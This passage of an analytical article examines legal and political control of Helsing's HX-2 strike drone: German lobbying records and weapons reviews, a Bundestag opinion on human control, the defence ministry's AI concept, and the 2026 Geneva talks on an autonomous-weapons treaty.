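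The German lobby register contains no evidence that Helsing lobbied for the exclusion. In the Lobbyregister entry *Helsing Germany GmbH* (2026), updated on 1 June, the company reports spending between €520,001 and €530,000 on lobbying in 2024, with the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff. It lists no specific legislative projects and states that its lobbying does not currently concern changes to laws or regulations. The register cannot rule out earlier contacts or contacts in Brussels, because Helsing's first entry dates from September 2025, more than a year after the Act took effect, and the register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government rather than the EU institutions. Helsing also belongs to eight associations, including the digital industry's Bitkom and the German security and defence industry's federation, but membership alone does not show that it influenced their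 positions on the Act.

### Weapons law and European money

International humanitarian law still binds any army that uses the HX-2. Its commanders must distinguish between military targets and civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to the Bundestag opinion of November 2026, as reported by Monroy, these duties fall on the people responsible and not on the machine, so an army cannot excuse an unlawful attack by blaming the software.

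Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The German defence ministry carries out this review for weapon systems with AI components. The duty falls on the state, not Helsing, and the state need not publish the result. The review is therefore a weak substitute for outside scrutiny, but it can stop a purchase or lead to restrictions on how soldiers use the weapon.

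Software updates make the review harder. Helsing withholds from Ukrainian forces the HX-2's ability to find and attack targets without a link. If an update switched it on, the airframe and warhead would stay the same, but the legal question would change. Under its AI concept, the ministry wants regular automated testing of AI systems. Such tests can show that an update has made recognition worse, but lawyers would still have to judge whether the new function is lawful.

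The reviewers also need to know what the software does. AfD members of the Bundestag asked whether the Bundeswehr requires companies such as Helsing to disclose their source code. In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the federal government replied only that contracts make provision for key technologies. The members also asked who is responsible under international law if a software error leads to an attack on civilians. The government answered that this could be legally assessed only case by case.

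The EU does set a condition on the weapons research it funds. Article 10 of Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which established the European Defence Fund, bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The fund may still support early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

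This bar would have little effect on the HX-2. It concerns development subsidies, so it doesn't stop private investors from financing a weapon or member states from buying one. A drone with a working confirmation step also offers the possibility of human control. Its makers could add that it is built to strike vehicles, but that argument is weak because vehicles have people inside them. Helsing's German company also reported receiving no public grant above €10,000 in 2024. The standard was vague from the start. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, found consensus on the concept of human control but found that it was unclear how to put it into practice.

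### The Bundestag opinion

Nicole Gohlke, a member of the Bundestag for the Left Party, asked parliament's research service what international humanitarian law requires in practice. The service's 23-page legal opinion, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), completed on 6 November, covers autonomous weapons in general. It represents its specialist authors' view, not parliament's, and is not legally binding.

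The Bundestag study concludes that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves. Whether a person or a machine decides on an attack, the result must comply with humanitarian law. According to passages quoted in Wiegold's *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (2026), the law does not specify which decisions a person must take part in. The necessary degree of human intervention depends mainly on the state of the technology and on what the weapon can do.

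Monroy reports that, according to the opinion, weapons cannot currently identify and select targets lawfully without human intervention, because judging whether a person or object is a legitimate target requires an understanding of context that algorithms lack. For example, recognition software can match the outline of a tank, but the outline doesn't show whether the crew is surrendering.

The opinion groups its criteria for effective control under five headings:

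- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- monitoring and the ability to step in
- effective means of intervention
- attribution of responsibility

The HX-2's confirmation step helps with the third and fourth of these until the operator approves the target. Whether an operator understands the system and can predict its behaviour depends on training and on the software's error rates, which have not been published.

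The paper argues that losing the link to a weapon, and with it the ability to intervene, does not automatically end human control. It describes conditions under which an attack without a link might still be acceptable. The weapon must be limited to a specific target that people identified beforehand, within a very small area and a very short time. It must reliably shut down or return at those limits, and its behaviour must remain predictable if a sensor fails. Before the mission, commanders must also be able to establish with sufficient probability that the attack will comply with the law. The German text presents most of these conditions as demands made by others, so they are better evidence of where the legal debate stands than of rules already in force.

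Helsing says that in Ukraine an HX-2 turns back if it loses its link before confirmation, which would be more cautious than these conditions require. An HX-2 that instead kept searching a large area for any main battle tank would fail the first condition.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the opinion. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, a former expert at the UN talks who co-hosts a podcast with Wiegold, told him that strike drones raise no control problem when soldiers use them correctly. Gohlke said that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law". Her claim goes further than the opinion, which allows such attacks in principle. Sauer's reading is closer to the text, but he assumes correct use, which critics doubt soldiers can guarantee under fire.

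Monroy's article also attributes to the opinion a sentence saying that less human interaction is needed in air combat or at sea than in cities. The same sentence appears in the defence ministry's AI concept, and the opinion has a chapter on the ministry's guidelines. The researchers were therefore probably reporting the ministry's position rather than their own legal finding.

The opinion's other special case is swarms, which make the criteria of monitoring and intervention especially hard to meet because one operator supervises many drones. The AfD members had also asked about swarms, and suggested that significant human control over them would no longer be possible. The government replied that it saw no danger to the weapons' effectiveness and that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law. It did not explain how one operator would supervise a swarm.

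### Control without interaction

The German government has loosened its language since 2020. In that year it told the Bundestag that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon, including its limits and conditions. Decisions about lethal force in particular had to remain with a human (government answer quoted in Eckert, *Autonome Waffen*, 2026). The new AI concept, in force since 9 April 2026, commits the Bundeswehr to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, but states that human control is not the same as human interaction. Under the concept, people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it.

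The ministry gave Eckert two examples. In the first, a person activates a ship's defence system, which then fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. Missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. There are usually few civilians nearby at sea, though a small boat is easier to misidentify than a missile. The second is suppressive fire, which forces enemy soldiers to take cover, in this case so that others can rescue isolated troops. The ministry thinks this too could happen without further human interaction. The weapon would be firing at positions with people in them, and civilians may be sheltering nearby, so what the person knew when authorising the fire matters much more than in the first example.

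Eckert concludes that the ministry now understands human control more broadly than before. The ministry's position has changed, but less than a side-by-side reading of the two texts suggests. The 2020 wording already concerned the use of a weapon as a whole, which could allow a machine to carry out individual steps, and the ministry still maintains that a human makes the decision to use military force. However, it now states openly that a weapon can be under human control while nobody interacts with it during an attack. When asked which steps of an attack a person must decide, the ministry gave no general answer. Elsewhere the same concept describes AI as a tool that supports decisions and "not itself as an autonomous decision-maker", which is hard to reconcile with the suppressive-fire example.

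Germany's promise to reject autonomous weapons is also narrower than it sounds. The government told the AfD members that it opposes fully autonomous weapons outside human control and wants an international ban on them. In a footnote to the AI concept, the ministry defines lethal autonomous weapon systems as those that are intended primarily to use lethal force only against people and that perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control. A drone built to attack tanks falls outside this definition even if it searches for and strikes them without human approval. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the international lawyer Marxsen (2026) considers the idea of relevant human control still too imprecise and urges Germany to press for international rules.

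## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and Germany's part in them

The international rules that Marxsen wants Germany to press for would most naturally come from the CCW, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The CCW is a framework to which states can add protocols. It has five so far, each on one kind of weapon or problem, and each binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese report based on the conference documents.

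A new protocol usually starts in an expert group, which discusses the problem and drafts text. The parties then decide whether to open negotiations, at their annual meeting or at a review conference, held about every five years. If the negotiators produce a draft, the parties decide whether to adopt it, and if they do, each government chooses whether to ratify it. The parties decide by consensus, which in the CCW means that no state objects, so any one of them can block a protocol at any stage before ratification. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, as the *Guardian* noted in a report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Its latest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

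### The two-tier proposal

Most states that want a treaty favour a "two-tier" model, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Proposals differ on which weapons to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people. The EU's version, described in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, would ban systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. This would change much less, because using such systems is already unlawful.

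For the remaining weapons, the Red Cross proposes limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. It reasons that the longer and more widely a weapon operates, the harder it is to predict whom it will hit (Fersen 2026, *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*).

Applied to an anti-tank drone such as the HX-2, the Red Cross version would work roughly as follows.

| Proposed rule | Operator confirms each target | Drone searches and attacks without a link |
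|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Unlikely to apply | Depends on the software's error rate, which Helsing has not published |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Unlikely to apply | Probably does not apply if the drone looks only for tanks, but does if it also looks for soldiers |
| Limit on target types | Little effect | Could allow tanks but exclude lorries and cars |
| Limits on area and duration | Little effect | Drone must stay near the reported position and give up after a set time |
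| Limit on scale | Could cap the number of drones per operator | Could cap the number of drones searching at once |

The middle column is based on the assumption that the software blocks any attack that has not been confirmed. The tank is a borderline case because it has a crew. However, the Red Cross suggested in 2021 that states could limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which include tanks.

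Helsing could therefore keep selling the HX-2 in the form it describes, and its competitors would face the same limits. In its statements on human control, from Scherf's promise at the launch to Brünjes's account of a lost link, the company discusses its own products and neither endorses nor opposes a treaty.

### What the September report lost

In 2023 the parties told the Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group had ten days of meetings a year until 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that on the last day, 4 September, diplomats doubted that states would agree on international rules for using autonomous weapons, because the United States and Russia were opposed. The group adopted a report that day, but only after removing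 much of the chair's June draft.

Delegations listed the losses at a preparatory meeting the following week, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript:

- the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable (Brazil, Ireland and Norway)
- a new legal review after a weapon has been modified (Ireland)
- human authorisation of major changes to a mission or its targets (Norway)
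- ethical considerations (Ireland and Cuba)
- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which had broad support (the Red Cross)

Two of these are directly relevant to the HX-2. A duty to review modified weapons would have covered a software update that lets the drone attack without a link. The rule on authorising changes could have applied to a drone that fails to find the reported tank and targets another one.

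The report keeps most of the restrictive tier but less of the bans. According to 日本時事新聞, it calls for a responsible chain of human command, suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. It also states that responsibility for using such a weapon cannot pass to a machine. France and Spain told the preparatory meeting that the report contained both prohibitions and regulations, while Brazil complained that the language on prohibitions had become weaker. Both descriptions fit a text that repeats what humanitarian law already forbids and adds no new ban.

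Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

### The General Assembly vote

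The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Germany presumably voted in favour, since it had called for negotiations a week earlier, but 日本時事新聞 names only the five opponents and China. The resolution puts political pressure on the CCW but cannot change its consensus rule.

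### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three plans for the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A compromise that most states backed early in the week gave negotiators until 2028, with 15 days a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never formally adopted one.

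*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text from that point on. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the wording is the most detailed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
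| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

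Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold says the United States also helped to weaken the text earlier, but he attributes the final objections to Russia alone. A mandate to "negotiate" would have committed states to bargaining over a text, whereas a group that "elaborates" an instrument can more easily end with guidelines. The conference adopted the weaker wording shortly before five in the morning on 21 November.

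The mandate requires the expert group to write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028 with a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will contain any bans. Since the group adopts its report by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol.

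Even so, the mandate goes further than the one from 2023, because the group must now write an instrument rather than collect elements for one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which called this "a significant step forward", though a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already using such technology and that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. The Red Cross spoke of a missed opportunity but saw a strong signal in the number of states that wanted to negotiate. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 CCW parties ready to do so. By the end of the conference, press reports put the number of states in favour of binding rules at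 about 100.

### Why Russia and the United States object

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Existing law does apply, but it does not specify which decisions a person must take, as the Bundestag's researchers found. If each state decides this for itself, an army can describe almost any arrangement as human control.

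The United States made a more practical case in a paper of 4 November. It argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can make attacks safer for civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. But a government can abandon a non-binding document as quickly as it adopted it. The American timetable also weakens the argument from speed, because it would have produced a first version two years after the seven states' deadline for a draft protocol, although ratification does take years.

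Some of the doubts came from states that did not oppose binding rules. Singapore called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but thought a premature one would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Ukraine, the country with the most experience of such drones, said the instrument's effectiveness would depend on whether states were ready to accept it.

### Germany's position

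German governments have long said they want rules. An earlier coalition agreement promised to work for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to stol.it's *Killerroboter auf Vormarsch*. At the time, Germany and France proposed a code of conduct, which a campaigner dismissed as toothless because it would not be binding. In a paper for the other CCW states, Germany (2024) promised to work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and the regulation of weapons with autonomous functions.

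In 2026 Germany became more specific about how the talks should proceed. On 31 August it joined a statement, delivered by Brazil, that supported the two-tier approach and described the June draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The following week it called the weakened report "an excellent result" and asked for further work on "a meaningful instrument", without mentioning negotiations. On 22 October it was one of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It did not sponsor the paper in which seven states demanded a protocol within a year.

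Eckert reports that Germany also intervened in the Geneva talks to say that permanent direct control by a human is not necessary. Earlier drafts had contained a similar sentence, and a United Nations transcript records that Turkey complained on 31 August that it had disappeared. According to Italy's summary, the adopted report accepts that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

The German statement rejects only one very strict standard, permanent direct control, and does not say at which point a person must decide. Taken literally, it is hard to dispute, because an operator who confirms a tank and then lets the HX-2 dive by itself does not have permanent direct control. But it would also fit a drone that searches for its target without a link, or the suppressive fire that the defence ministry considers possible without further human interaction. Germany can therefore support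 a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons and still buy most of the systems it might want, particularly under the ministry's narrow definition of the term.

Other European governments took different positions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and that another round of discussion would not resolve the open questions. Ireland, which also backed the one-year deadline, rejected any simple extension of the old mandate and regretted that predictability and traceability had been dropped from the report. France was closer to Germany. It could accept a negotiating mandate but was willing to accept whatever had consensus. Britain did not join the October appeal and asked for a mandate with broad support. It insisted that the human, never the system, exercises judgement under the law. That position concerns responsibility and does not specify when the human has to act.

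Some NATO members supported negotiations, as did neutral Austria and Ireland. Belgium, which belongs to NATO, sponsored the one-year deadline. Norway, a member that borders Russia, also called for negotiations and said they should aim for a binding instrument. A wish to protect weapons programmes therefore does not fully explain the positions of NATO members.

### A treaty without Russia

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now look outside the CCW. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler had already suggested other formats in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), after Russia boycotted a round of talks that March. One route is the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. A group of willing states could also negotiate among themselves. Germany told the preparatory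 meeting that the CCW was the right place for the issue. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere.

The main objection to such a treaty is that it would bind European states but not Russia. The objection is wrong if it means that only European states are likely to join, since Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and many African states also want to negotiate. It is more persuasive about the military situation on NATO's eastern border, where only one side would have accepted limits. A CCW protocol might not change that, because Russia could agree to the text and never ratify it.

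Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW point to landmines and cluster munitions. The CCW failed to agree on a ban on either, so willing states wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. *Code and Conflict*, an analysis from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, argues that rules on autonomous weapons would likewise reduce risks even if some states stayed out. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and trade in mines almost ceased, even among non-members. The cluster munitions treaty also affected companies. The American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, although the United States had not joined. But neither treaty stopped Russia from using the weapons in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both kinds to Kyiv.

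The landmine treaty has also lost members where the threat is greatest. In a paper from November 2024, Germany (2024) still urged all remaining countries to join. The next year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, including Norway, but the departures support the objection, because these governments gave up a one-sided ban once they no longer felt safe. The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

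Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them, but they couldn't tell by looking at an HX-2 whether its software requires an operator to confirm targets. How much a one-sided treaty would weaken a European army would depend on its terms. Under the Red Cross's proposal, the army could still fire HX-2s at tanks that an operator has confirmed, and perhaps let them search a small area for a few minutes without a link. It would have to give up long searches of wide areas without an operator, which would be most useful if Russia jammed the whole front.
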